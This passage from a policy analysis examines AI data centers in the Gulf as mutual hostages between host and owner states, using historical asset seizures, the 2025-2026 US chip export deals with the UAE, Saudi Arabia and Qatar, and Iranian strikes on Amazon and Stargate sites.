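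War damage is a separate risk, and insuring against it has become expensive in the Gulf. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of cover rose nineteen-fold after the war with Iran began, to $5 million for every $100 million of coverage. At that price, insuring $4 billion of buildings and equipment would cost $200 million, or about a month's revenue for a new 100 MW site. Insurers also reduced how much they would cover.

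### Data embassies

A data embassy is a site, or part of one, where the host agrees to let another country's law apply. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* describes Emirati and Saudi proposals for such "digital embassies", in which foreign governments and companies would keep their data and systems under their own national laws. In 2025, Just Security reported that some commentators had suggested a similar arrangement for the American clusters in the Gulf. It was not known whether American officials had adopted the idea or the local partners would accept it.

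A data embassy could protect a company from demands that look like ordinary regulation. A host court could no longer order the operator to hand over a customer's files, and an inspector could not enter the server rooms without the owner state's consent. If the police entered anyway, both governments would know that the host had broken the agreement, so a smaller hostage would be enough to hold the host to its promise.

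The protection would depend on what the agreement covered. An agreement that covered only data would leave the host free to tax the site, raise its electricity price or stop the chips at customs. Even a broad agreement could not keep soldiers out or supply the site with power. A host with fewer small ways to pressure the company might also turn more quickly to large ones, such as a shutdown.

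## What happened when states held each other's assets before?

Governments have often taken foreign property, but the owner's government has seldom held something of similar importance in return. Four cases since 1975 come close to such mutual exposure, involving military bases in Turkey, leased aircraft in Russia, energy companies in Germany and Russia, and a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. All four arrangements broke down, so they are better evidence of how such arrangements fail than of how often.

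### American arms and Turkish bases

In the early 1970s Turkey's armed forces relied on American equipment, while the United States monitored the Soviet Union from Turkish soil. *NSSM 227*, a US government study from August 1975 held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, put the American share of Turkey's military equipment at over 90%. The United States had roughly two dozen facilities in Turkey, including Incirlik air base, a fuel depot and several intelligence stations.

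Turkey and the United States had never agreed on how their promises of bases and military aid depended on each other. In 1966 Turkey proposed an agreement that would have tied the bases to continued American military aid. American negotiators rewrote the draft completely, and the two sides signed a compromise in 1969. When the United States stopped supplying arms in 1975, Turkey argued that this broke an essential part of the agreement and released Turkey from its own obligations. The United States replied that the agreement was still valid.

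American leverage over Turkey had worked once before. In 1964 President Johnson warned Turkey not to use American-supplied equipment for a landing on Cyprus, where the Greek and Turkish communities were in conflict, and Turkey held back. In 1974, after a Greek-backed coup on the island, Turkey invaded with American weapons and eventually took about 40% of Cyprus. Congress banned arms shipments to Turkey from February 5, 1975, although President Ford opposed the ban.

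The Office of the Historian's *Turkey After the US Arms Cutoff*, an American intelligence memorandum from the month of the ban, reports that Turkish leaders had considered a cut-off "unthinkable" and apparently made no plans for one. Turkey had received only 16 of the 40 F-4E fighters it had bought. The memorandum predicted that the air force would suffer seriously within about three months. By August the air force was stripping some planes for parts and had cut flying hours. Italian-built fighters and German submarines made up part of the loss, but no other supplier could provide all the spare parts for an American-built force.

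Turkey took almost six months to retaliate. In June it warned that it would restrict the bases and asked for talks on them within 30 days. On July 24 the House of Representatives voted 223 to 206 against partially lifting the ban, and the next day Turkey announced that it was taking control of the installations. In *Statement on Suspension of United States Military Operations in Turkey*, Ford (1975) recalled that he had repeatedly warned the House of such consequences. A majority of the House therefore took the risk despite a clear threat that the president himself had passed on.

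Even then, Turkey restricted only some American activities. It stopped work at four intelligence stations, according to the US Department of State's *Restrictions on US Military Activities Kargaburun and Izmir* (1975), and began to cut the special privileges of American personnel. It did not interfere with the main work of Incirlik, which it regarded as a NATO base. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library study attributes this caution to the government's wish to keep the alliance, and notes that Turkish generals were attached to American equipment and training.

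Turkey gained little from the installations themselves. Its officers could supervise the intelligence stations but had no obvious way to use them in place of the Americans. More than two years later, the US Department of State's *US Turkish Defense Cooperation Kargaburun Loran Station* (1977) was still discussing how to return a radio navigation station to normal operation, and what training and money a handover would require. Turkey could, however, deny the stations to Washington. Time's *Turkey Eyeless in Ankara* reported that satellite pictures would now go to stations in Ethiopia, where reception was worse. The bases were thus close to being a hostage that its holder has no reason to keep for its own sake.

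Closing them seems to have had some effect. On October 2 the House voted 237 to 176 to ease the embargo, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *House lifts arms ban on Turkey*. Support had grown by 31 votes in ten weeks, though the administration had also lobbied hard. The rest of the embargo lasted much longer. Uslu's *The Cooperation Amid Problems* dates the repeal votes to July 26 and August 1, 1978, and the end of Turkey's restrictions to October 9. In between, Carter's *Memorandum From the President on United States-Turkey Military Cooperation* (1978) certified that Turkey was acting in good faith on Cyprus, though Turkish troops were still there.

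The embargo therefore failed in its main purpose, while closing the bases worked only slowly. Turkey also used the reopening to bargain. In May 1979, Papers Past's *Turkey stalls on vital U.S. bases* reported that some bases had reopened for only one year and that Turkey expected more help with its economic crisis. According to the congressional audit office (GAO, 1982), an agreement in March 1980 restored the earlier level of American activity. In return, the United States promised only its "best effort" to provide aid.

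### Leased aircraft in Russia

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its airlines were flying about 500 aircraft that belonged to foreign leasing companies, many based in Ireland. Russia had the aircraft on its territory, but Western companies and governments controlled the supply of new planes, certified parts, technical support and much of the insurance. They could also seize any of the aircraft that landed in a country friendly to the West.

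After Russia invaded, Western governments made the first move against the leases. McGuireWoods, a law firm that represented one of the leasing companies, recounts that the companies rushed to end their leases and recover the planes after the sanctions. The European Union had given them until March 28 to wind up existing contracts, but Russia barred the planes' return before that date, and very few ever left. A notice period is meant to let the parties withdraw in an orderly way, but the holder of the assets also learns from it how long it has to act. Chavez's proposal to warn trusted partners before cutting off AI technology would carry the same risk if American companies still had chips in the partner's territory.

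The planes were very useful to Russia. In June 2025, more than three years after Boeing and Airbus had stopped supplying parts and support, most of the 147 aircraft in a large insurance case were still in Russia and carrying passengers, according to the London barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court (2025). Airlines took parts from some planes to keep others flying, as the Turkish air force had done, and bought parts from middlemen. Reuters found in customs records that at least $1.2 billion worth of aircraft parts reached Russian airlines between May 2022 and June 2023, despite the sanctions.

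Yet holding the planes was worth less than owning them, because an airline that flew one abroad risked losing it. Many therefore stayed on domestic routes. In 2023 the Irish leasing company AerCap received about $645 million from a Russian insurer in a settlement over 17 aircraft and five engines leased to Aeroflot. Russia could have kept using them without paying, but it paid partly because clear title would let Aeroflot fly the planes abroad again.

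The leasing companies had to go to court over most of the loss. The Judiciary of England and Wales' *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (2025) summarizes six cases over aircraft and engines insured for more than $4.5 billion. The companies had two kinds of cover, one for war risks and one for other losses, and the insurers disputed which applied. The judge found that the Russian government's ban on returning the planes had caused the loss, so the war-risk insurers had to pay. AerCap alone could recover about $1 billion, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AerCap’s $1 billion award in insurance case* (2025). Hausfeld's *Aviation disputes legal update on the Russian aircraft lessor policy claims* mentions another trial, planned for 2026, over policies the airlines had taken out.

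There is little sign that the exposure restrained either side. The possible loss of some $10 billion in aircraft did not stop Western governments from imposing sanctions, and the prospect of losing parts and new planes did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Neither outcome is surprising, because nobody had pledged the planes to secure a promise about Ukraine, and both sides had far more at stake in the war than the planes were worth. Insurance also made the planes a weaker hostage by moving much of the cost of losing them from the leasing companies to insurers.

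### Energy companies in Germany and Russia

Germany and Russia took each other's assets in a more direct exchange during their gas dispute. Gazprom Germania, the German subsidiary of Russia's state gas company, sold gas to local utilities and controlled Germany's largest gas store. Germany was exposed through power plants in Russia. Uniper, a German energy company, owned almost 84% of the Russian generator Unipro, and the Finnish company Fortum also had a large Russian subsidiary.

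At the end of March 2022, Gazprom announced that it was giving up Gazprom Germania, leaving it unclear who would own the company. On April 4 the German government put its energy regulator in charge as trustee. This kept the trading business and the gas storage facility running but did not protect the gas supply. In May, Moscow barred Russian companies from dealing with Gazprom Germania and most of its subsidiaries, which then had to buy gas elsewhere at much higher prices. Germany had to lend the company billions of euros. It took full ownership of the company, now called SEFE, in November, and the European Commission approved a recapitalization of about €6.3 billion the following month.

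Germany had urgently wanted to prevent the collapse of Gazprom Germania, which would have left many utilities short of gas, and it had succeeded. But much of the company's value had depended on its Russian supplier. A host state might likewise accept a poor investment and seize a cluster to keep its hospitals' computer systems running.

Russia waited a year to respond in kind. On April 25, 2023, President Putin placed Uniper's stake in Unipro and Fortum's Russian business under temporary state management. The Kremlin described the assets as a fund to compensate Russia if Western countries expropriated Russian property. In effect, Russia was openly taking hostages after the relationship had collapsed.

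These assets were poor hostages for that purpose. Uniper had already tried to sell its Russian business and had written its value down to one euro, while Fortum wrote off about €1.7 billion after the takeover. A hostage is safe when it is worth more to its owner than to its holder, but these plants kept generating electricity for Russia when their owners had largely given them up. Threatening to keep them could do little more harm to Uniper, and Russia had a good reason to keep them whatever Germany did.

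Both governments began with measures they called temporary. A temporary measure let Germany return the company later, but it also made the first step easier to take. Just over seven months later, Germany owned the company outright.

### Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips, such as diodes and transistors, that carmakers use in large numbers. Its head office and some of its factories are in Europe, but its parent company, Wingtech, is Chinese. Before the dispute over control of the company, about 70% of its shipments came from a plant in Dongguan, China, that packages and tests chips, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). So although the Netherlands could take control of the company, China could stop most of its shipments.

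The Dutch government moved first, using an emergency law at the end of September 2025 to take control of major decisions at Nexperia. Soon afterwards, an Amsterdam court suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as chief executive of Nexperia and put almost all of its shares under outside management. The minister said that Zhang had been moving production capacity, money and intellectual property to China. According to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted by Law in Action, American officials had told their Dutch counterparts in June that Zhang's position was an obstacle to keeping Nexperia off a trade blacklist. The minister denied acting because of foreign pressure.

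China stopped exports of the chips from Dongguan in early October. Within weeks Honda had cut production in North America, and other carmakers were warning that they might have to stop assembly lines. A car needs every one of its chips, so a shortage of parts worth a few cents each could hold up products worth tens of thousands of dollars. China began to allow some exports again in November, and the Dutch minister suspended his order on November 19. But the court's measures remained in force, so Wingtech did not regain control of its company.

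The Dutch government had good information about where Nexperia packaged its chips, but the exposure did not stop it from acting. It may have thought that China would hesitate to hurt its own plant and customers. Once carmakers began to run short of chips, both governments had a reason to back down, but each had already taken a step it could not fully undo. The companies and workers who suffered much of the harm had no say in either decision.

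Nexperia then began to split into two businesses. Its European side stopped sending silicon wafers to the Dongguan plant, and the Chinese side started looking for other suppliers in the last quarter of 2025. By September 2026, Yicai Global reported that the plant had resumed operations. That month a Dongguan court froze 2.1 billion yuan (about $300 million) of Nexperia's assets at Wingtech's request, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026).

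The European side also went to court, seeking $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three other defendants that it claims built a competing supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech rejects the claim. A Dutch court has granted an injunction protecting Nexperia's intellectual property in the EU (Evertiq, 2026, *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages*), so the Chinese side may be able to make chips that it can't freely sell in Europe.

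On November 11 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech and related parties to withdraw some of their claims in China, with penalties of up to €300 million if they refused. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper. The court-appointed officials are looking for investors to buy a majority or minority stake in Nexperia. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that the officials deny planning to divide the company, while Wingtech says the officials themselves proposed separating the Chinese operations.

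Both sides have made some use of what they hold, but each has had to spend more than a year replacing what the other controls. Wingtech's shares lost over 70% of their value in 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). As each side finds replacements, it has less to lose from a final break, so a dispute in which both sides start out with much to lose can become harder to settle over time, even if neither gets what it originally wanted.

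### What failed exchanges can't tell us

A list of failures can't show how often exchanges fail, so these cases don't establish that mutual exposure is useless or dangerous. Suppose that 400 pairs of states are exposed to each other and that in another 100 pairs only one side is exposed. If mutual exposure reduces the yearly chance of a seizure from 6% to 2%, about eight seizures a year will occur among the 400 pairs and six among the 100. Anyone who studied only those 14 seizures would find mutual exposure in most of them and might blame it, although it had cut the risk by two-thirds.

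Successful exchanges are hard to count because nothing happens. The 1975 closure of the Turkish bases, for example, is much better known than the later renewal of the agreement covering them. That agreement, made in 1980, paired American equipment and training with access to the bases, much as Turkey had wanted in 1966. Uslu describes years of Turkish complaints about it. For 1988, Congress approved $525 million of the $913 million in aid that the administration had requested. Turkey delayed ratifying an extension of the agreement but didn't close the bases. In 1990, when cooperation over Iraq's occupation of Kuwait had brought the two governments closer, they let the agreement renew automatically for five years.

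Counts of expropriation give a rough idea of the wider risk. Kobrin counted 511 forced takeovers by 76 developing countries between 1960 and 1976, affecting 1,535 foreign firms. That is about 30 takeovers a year, or an average of one every two and a half years for each country on his list. The average for all developing countries would be lower, because he left out those that took nothing. Most of the governments took over particular firms or industries, while a few took over foreign business on a large scale.

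The risk has also changed greatly over time. Tomz and Wright (2010) found in *Sovereign Theft* that expropriations were concentrated in the 1960s and 1970s, and that governments tended to default on their debts in other periods. Those two decades followed decolonization, when many new governments were taking back control of mines and oil fields. This makes it hard to apply a single long-run average to a data center built in 2026.

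Even a complete count of seizures would leave out a company that accepted a higher tax because it feared a takeover, or a government that dropped a plan because it feared retaliation. Companies also tend to invest where they already expect good treatment. If few hosts seize clusters, fear of retaliation may have deterred them, or the companies may have chosen friendly hosts. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare similar relationships with different amounts of exposure, and to observe threats as well as seizures.

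The four failures are still useful evidence about the limits of hostages. In each case, at least one government cared more about a national security question than about the exposed assets, and hostages are expected to fail when the temptation to break a promise is that large. The cases are weaker evidence about smaller temptations, such as tolerating some chip smuggling or demanding a better electricity price. They also suggest that governments often misjudge what the other side will do. Turkish leaders did not believe that Congress would stop the arms, and Congress stopped them despite a clear warning about the bases.

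### From aircraft to chips

Of the four assets, the leased aircraft are the most like AI chips. Both are expensive machines designed by a few Western companies, and a host can keep both running for some time without those companies' help. Russia's experience suggests that withdrawing support makes seized machines more expensive to run and less reliable, but doesn't quickly make them useless. Chips may be even easier to keep running than planes, because few of them fail each year.

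Russian airlines could find aircraft parts outside the manufacturers' control because many companies around the world repair, store and trade them. A state hosting AI chips could buy a power supply or a cooling pump from another supplier, but it couldn't order a compatible Nvidia processor from an independent factory. Smugglers might bring in some chips, though probably not enough to renew a very large cluster. Nexperia's Chinese plant found new wafers within a year, but it needed them for simple transistors that many factories can make.

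Age matters even more, because seized chips would benefit the host for a much shorter time than seized airliners. An airliner can fly for 25 years or longer, so one that Russia kept in 2022 used up only about a sixth of its working life over the next four years. In the earlier model of seizure, a batch of chips loses four-fifths of its original value in that time.

The same ageing would make a late settlement harder. Planes have a large second-hand market, so a leasing company could rent a recovered plane to another airline. Aeroflot also had reason to pay for a clear title even after 18 months. The London judgment came 39 months after Russia banned the planes' return. Under the same model, a batch of chips would have lost about 65% of its original value by then. A host that wanted to trade a seized cluster for concessions would have to strike a deal within months, while the owner still wanted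 the chips back.

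## What have the Gulf agreements of 2025 and 2026 shown?

The Gulf chip agreements came close to a deliberate exchange of hostages, in that the UAE promised to invest in American data centers while American companies put chips into Emirati ones. But they are a limited test of the theory, because few of the promised chips had reached the Gulf by the summer of 2026, and by then the war with Iran had damaged some of the American sites already there.

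### The terms of May 2025

On May 15, 2025, President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled plans for G42's 5-gigawatt (GW) campus in Abu Dhabi, which would begin with 1 GW. Only American cloud companies and other approved providers could use the computing power, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The department did not say how many chips would be allowed, but press reports put the number at 500,000 a year, with a fifth going to G42. Just Security reported that Saudi Arabia would get about 1 GW of computing power as part of a broader $600 billion deal.

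In return, the UAE made an unusual promise to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers "at least as large and as powerful" as the ones on its own soil, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). This pledge supported an earlier Emirati commitment to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. The UAE also promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology.

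An Emirati stake in an American data center would be a fairly safe hostage, since Washington could freeze it but would gain little by doing so. The UAE would be more tempted to seize chips in Abu Dhabi because it could use them.

It is harder to judge whether the two hostages would be equal in size. Phillips-Robins and colleagues value a 100 MW American site at roughly $10 billion, so 5 GW would be worth about $500 billion. If the UAE financed all of that itself, it would have more at risk than the United States, since G42 would own part of the Abu Dhabi campus. But the pledge concerns the size of the data centers, not the Emirati share in them. The UAE could buy a tenth of a 5 GW project and claim to have matched the whole campus with only about $50 billion at risk.

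Promised money can serve as a hostage only once it arrives, and official figures for how much has arrived differ widely. The White House put Emirati direct investment in the United States at $35 billion in 2023. In July 2026 the Commerce Department put it at over $1 trillion. The larger figure presumably includes other kinds of holdings, or money the UAE has only promised.

The White House summary set no deadline for the matching investment and did not specify whether the chips or the money should come first, or what would happen if either side fell behind. Turkey and the United States had left a similar gap in their agreement on bases and military aid.

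### Fourteen months of licensing

Days before the Gulf trip, the administration announced it was dropping a Biden-era plan to limit chip sales to many countries. But older rules still required a licence for every sale of advanced chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia, and the licences came slowly. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips each. According to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), each allotment was enough to fill a 100 MW data center. G42 had wanted 100,000 chips a year, and Humain had announced 600,000 over three years.

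Humain received some of its chips in December, but the UAE waited longer. Its ambassador confirmed the first delivery in May 2026, a year after the announcement, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*.

According to Just Security, the Commerce Department approved the sales only after pushing the UAE to fulfil its investment pledges. Security worries also slowed the licences. G42 reportedly had ties to the Chinese company Huawei, and members of Congress repeated intelligence warnings about the UAE's wider relationship with China. The approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The timing doesn't prove that the purchase influenced the approvals, but it made them harder to defend as a judgment about security.

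The delay gave Washington leverage because G42 was putting up buildings that would earn nothing without chips. The embassy expected the first 500 MW of the campus to open in 2026. At 35,000 chips per 100 MW, that would take about 175,000 chips, five times what Washington had approved for G42. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay reduces the value of a 100 MW site by about $550 million, which comes to nearly $230 million a month for 500 MW. If the buildings had been finished, the UAE would have gained by paying anything less than that for each month of delay it avoided. The licences probably cost the UAE much less in 2025, when the buildings weren't ready.

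Whether Washington's pressure counts as hold-up depends on what the two governments had agreed. American officials could argue that they were only asking for investment the UAE had already promised, while Emirati officials could argue that they had promised it in exchange for chips. Since the published terms set no order for the investment and the chips, outsiders can't tell which side was late.

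### The July 2026 rule

In July 2026 the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement on advanced chips for selected users in the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lists them. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, are exempt, but state-owned companies don't qualify automatically. Eight American companies and their subsidiaries are also exempt, among them Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The exemption for G42 and its cloud business, Core42, lasts only until April 6, 2027. If they haven't become American companies by then, they will have to apply again.

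Everyone else in the UAE still needs a licence. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs disputes press reports that chips and military goods had become licence-free for the whole country. Its *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* explains that the rule gives the UAE wider access to licence exceptions, each of which has conditions.

The administration justified the rule mainly by its alliance with the UAE. The Federal Register notice cites decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's "key role" in the American campaign that began in February 2026, its investment in the United States and its own export controls. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, adds that the change would bring sales to American companies. Officials had also argued in 2025 that China would supply the Gulf if the United States didn't. That argument looked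 weak at the time, since Just Security noted that the first planned deployment of Huawei's AI chips outside China, in Malaysia, involved only 3,000 chips.

Critics thought Washington had given away too much. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concession on relations with China or Russia. It called control over compute potentially one of the United States' "most valuable geopolitical assets" and warned that the rule would encourage companies to build within range of Iranian drones. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* noted that Trump was encouraging data center construction in the Gulf even though he had signed an order in July 2025 declaring data centers critical to national security.

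The claim that Washington got nothing is slightly overstated, because the UAE had helped in the war and G42 had reportedly promised to become American. Rewarding past help may encourage other partners, but it gives Washington no new leverage over what the UAE does next.

### What Washington gave up

Since July, shipments to G42 go ahead unless someone acts to stop them, whereas before they needed approval from American officials. This makes the American promise of supply more believable, because officials can no longer quietly break it by delaying. The UAE has more reason to finish its buildings and less reason to keep a Chinese supplier in reserve. But American officials can also no longer enforce an investment pledge by delaying a licence.

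Washington also lost the chance to write conditions into each sale. Just Security explains that the limits on Chinese customers' remote use of Emirati data centers came from such conditions, so those limits no longer apply to licence-free chips. General bans on dangerous uses and users remain, but they are harder to enforce than licence conditions because a licence can require the buyer to report who is using the chips.

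As a partial substitute, G42 is testing a monitoring system that uses cryptography to track the work its clusters do and lets American officials check who is using them. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, welcomed the system but called it voluntary, in remarks quoted by the UAE Embassy. G42 has a strong incentive to keep the system running until April 2027. After that, its incentive will depend on whether it still needs American approval.

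The rule is a weak commitment in other ways. The department issued it without advance notice or public comment, as export control law allows, and could withdraw it in the same way. According to Just Security, the decision may be vulnerable to a change of leadership in Washington. G42's exemption lasts just under nine months. It resembles the temporary run permissions that engineers have proposed for chips, but it covers new purchases, and chips already delivered keep working after it expires. A buyer in this position has reason to order as many chips as it can before the deadline, and each delivery would leave it less exposed to a refusal in April.

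### An American G42

Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become "mostly owned by U.S. investors." In July, Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company was considering selling shares to American investors. As of early December, G42 has four months left to meet that promise.

The change would give the United States more legal authority over G42, but it would also give the UAE more American property to hold hostage. If the UAE seized G42's chips today, the loss would fall mostly on the company's Emirati owners. Suppose G42 had chips worth $10 billion and American investors bought 60% of the company. A seizure would then cost Americans $6 billion, while the former Emirati owners would keep the money from the sale.

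Joint ownership might still reduce hold-up. The remaining Emirati shareholders would lose part of whatever their government took from the company, and the American shareholders would lobby Washington against a cut-off. The effect would depend on the terms. Moving the headquarters without selling shares would give Washington jurisdiction without exposing American investors to losses. If shares were sold to investors who had no say in running the company, those investors would be exposed but have no control.

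### Qatar and Saudi Arabia

Washington has not extended the UAE's exemption to its neighbors. On November 23, 2026, it agreed to authorize up to 300,000 advanced chips for Qatar through 2028, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). "SI" stands for Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Up to 100,000 chips are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers that American companies operate in Qatar. The deal includes rules on physical security, remote access and customer checks, and the department will monitor compliance.

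Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026), a Dow Jones report, describes the larger group of data centers as American-owned, but the official announcement describes them only as American-operated. American companies would lose the hardware in a Qatari seizure only if they owned it.

The table compares what the main Gulf buyers hoped for with what Washington has allowed. The 2025 figures come from press reports and, for Saudi Arabia, from Humain's own announcement.

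| Buyer | Hoped for in 2025 | Approved in November 2025 | Position after the 2026 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 (UAE) | 100,000 a year | Up to 35,000 | No licence needed until April 6, 2027 |
| Humain (Saudi Arabia) | 600,000 over three years | Up to 35,000 | Not covered by the July rule |
| QAI (Qatar) | No figure announced | None | Up to 100,000 through 2028 |

After the July rule, Just Security predicted that Saudi Arabia, other Gulf states and Israel would ask for the same treatment as the UAE. Qatar got a large number of chips but had to accept conditions. An agreed quantity is easier to check than a general promise of access. The deal's end date gives both governments a natural point to renegotiate, but it may also weaken the deal in its last year if Qatar doubts that Washington will renew it.

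### Who held up whom

So far, most of the holdup has come from the US government. It controlled the chips, released them slowly and reportedly used the delay to press for investment. Some of the delay came from disagreements within the government rather than a plan, but the UAE stood to lose just as much on its buildings either way.

The UAE's bargaining position then improved in 2026 because it was useful in a war and had money to invest. Its ties to the president's family may also have helped. The improvement did not come from having a large stock of American chips to threaten, since only the first batch had reached G42 before the July rule. American companies had made large commitments, including $15.2 billion from Microsoft, but much of the construction was unfinished.

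No Gulf government is known to have cut the power to an American cluster, blocked chips from leaving or threatened to seize them. This is weak evidence of restraint, because in Thomas and Worrall's model even a host that might later act against its investors cooperates at this early stage. A better test will come in a few years if chip deliveries level off.

### Iran's attacks

The first serious damage to the American clusters came from Iran, a state outside the agreements. Its drone attacks on three Amazon sites on March 1, 2026, caused structural damage and disrupted power, according to the company's statement in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). The attacks also interrupted banking and payments across a region of 50 million people, and Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's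 Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reported that repairs would take months.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards then extended the threats to other companies, naming 18 technology companies, including Nvidia and G42, as "legitimate targets," according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). Around April 1, a day after the Guards threatened American companies, an Iranian strike reportedly damaged Amazon's operations in Bahrain again (Pattanaik, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*, 2026, citing the Financial Times).

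A few days later, the Guards released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, with "complete and utter annihilation," as translated in The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). According to Tarre's *Iran threat puts Stargate UAE data centre in focus* (2026), Iran would retaliate if the United States carried out its own threats against Iranian power plants.

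The two countries agreed to a ceasefire on June 17, but it collapsed in July. On July 21 the Guards said cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Just Security treated the strike as fact, but BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* found no confirmation from Amazon, Bahrain or the United States. Amazon's Bahrain service was already down from the earlier damage, and its status page showed no new effects.

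### A hostage that an outsider can destroy

Iran had used the American clusters as hostages to press Washington to promise to spare its power plants. Stargate was valuable to the American companies and the UAE, but Iran had no reason to want it intact. Because Iran was already at war, it would have lost little beyond the missiles by carrying out the threat. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) quotes a complaint that a $5,000 drone could take out a $20 billion facility. A single drone would probably damage only part of such a site, but Amazon's experience shows that limited damage can stop a service for months.

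It is unclear whether the threat restrained Washington. Satellite images suggested in July that construction at Stargate was continuing, which might mean that Washington held back, that Iran did, or that the defenses worked. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* reports that Iranian state media presented the July attack in Bahrain as a response to an alleged American strike on a nuclear plant under construction. If Iran did attack the site, it chose a poor target for putting pressure on the United States, because Amazon's service there had already been down for months.

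An outsider's attacks also weaken the promises between host and owner. Suppose the owner earns 60 by keeping its promise, 100 by breaking it and 30 with no deal, and the host would certainly seize the owner's cluster after a breach. With no outsider, the cluster must be worth at least 40 to the owner to deter a breach. If an outsider may destroy the cluster, the threat of seizure deters the owner less, because it could lose the cluster even if it keeps its promise. When the chance of destruction is d, the cluster must be worth at least 40/(1 − d). But if it is worth more than 30/d, the owner does better with no deal.

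| Chance that an outsider destroys the cluster | Minimum value that binds the owner | Maximum value the owner will expose |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | No limit |
| 10% | 44 | 300 |
| 30% | 57 | 100 |
| 40% | 67 | 75 |
| 50% | 80 | 60 |

If the chance of losing a whole site is above about 43%, no cluster is both large enough to bind the owner and small enough for the owner to risk. The real chance is surely lower in most years, but a chance well below 43% can still reduce how much companies are willing to build.

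The host becomes less patient too. In the earlier model of seizure, a 10% yearly chance that the company would leave cut what hosting was worth to a patient host from 3F to 1.35F, where F is one year's chip delivery. The same chance that an outsider destroys the site and the owner never returns has the same effect. Seized chips fall in value only from 2.5F to about 2F, because the host gets most of the benefit within two years. The host would now gain more by seizing the chips than by continuing to host them.

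The UAE has shown no sign of doing this, and the model leaves out an important reason. A host under attack may need the owner state's weapons and support as well as its chips. That need can keep the two governments together even if a shared enemy destroys the hosted compute that was meant to do so. The July rule that loosened controls on chip exports to the UAE also gave its armed forces easier access to American military goods.

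A shared enemy can also divide host and owner if the host believes the owner drew the attack. CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* reports that Gulf officials were asking whether their ties to Washington had made them safer or made them targets. It also says that Amazon's Gulf infrastructure was processing targeting data for American forces while running local banking and government services, and that Washington had not meaningfully consulted Gulf governments before the war. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* likewise attributes the attacks to the sites' military use. A host that feared such attacks could ask for a ban on military work in its clusters, but it would have trouble checking whether the owner complied.

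CSIS thought that states with looser ties to Washington had suffered less and suggested Qatar and Kuwait as models for the others. But Iranian strikes had halted gas production at Qatar's Ras Laffan plant, so Qatar's caution protected it only partly. In November, Qatar agreed to take up to 300,000 American chips, which suggests that the attacks had not deterred its government from hosting.

The asset manager Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund would go ahead. Soliman (2026) argues in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* that Iran meant to create hesitation about the region's AI plans and failed. That judgment may be premature, because companies with half-finished buildings have reason to complete them even if they would not start them again. The number of new projects will be better evidence than the survival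 of old ones.

### Did the clusters draw American protection?

In theory, exposed American property might have made the Gulf safer by acting as a tripwire. A tripwire force is too small to stop an attack, but its soldiers' deaths would push their own government into the war. Schelling's example in *Arms and Influence* (1966) was the American garrison of about 7,000 in West Berlin. He asked what so few soldiers could do against the Soviet army and answered, "Bluntly, they can die." He thought Washington would then have no graceful way to stay out.

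After the Gulf deals, some observers speculated that the data center investments were meant to secure American support for the region's defense even after oil lost its importance. Shortly before the war, CSIS predicted that compute would tie Washington to the Gulf more tightly than official American strategy recognized.

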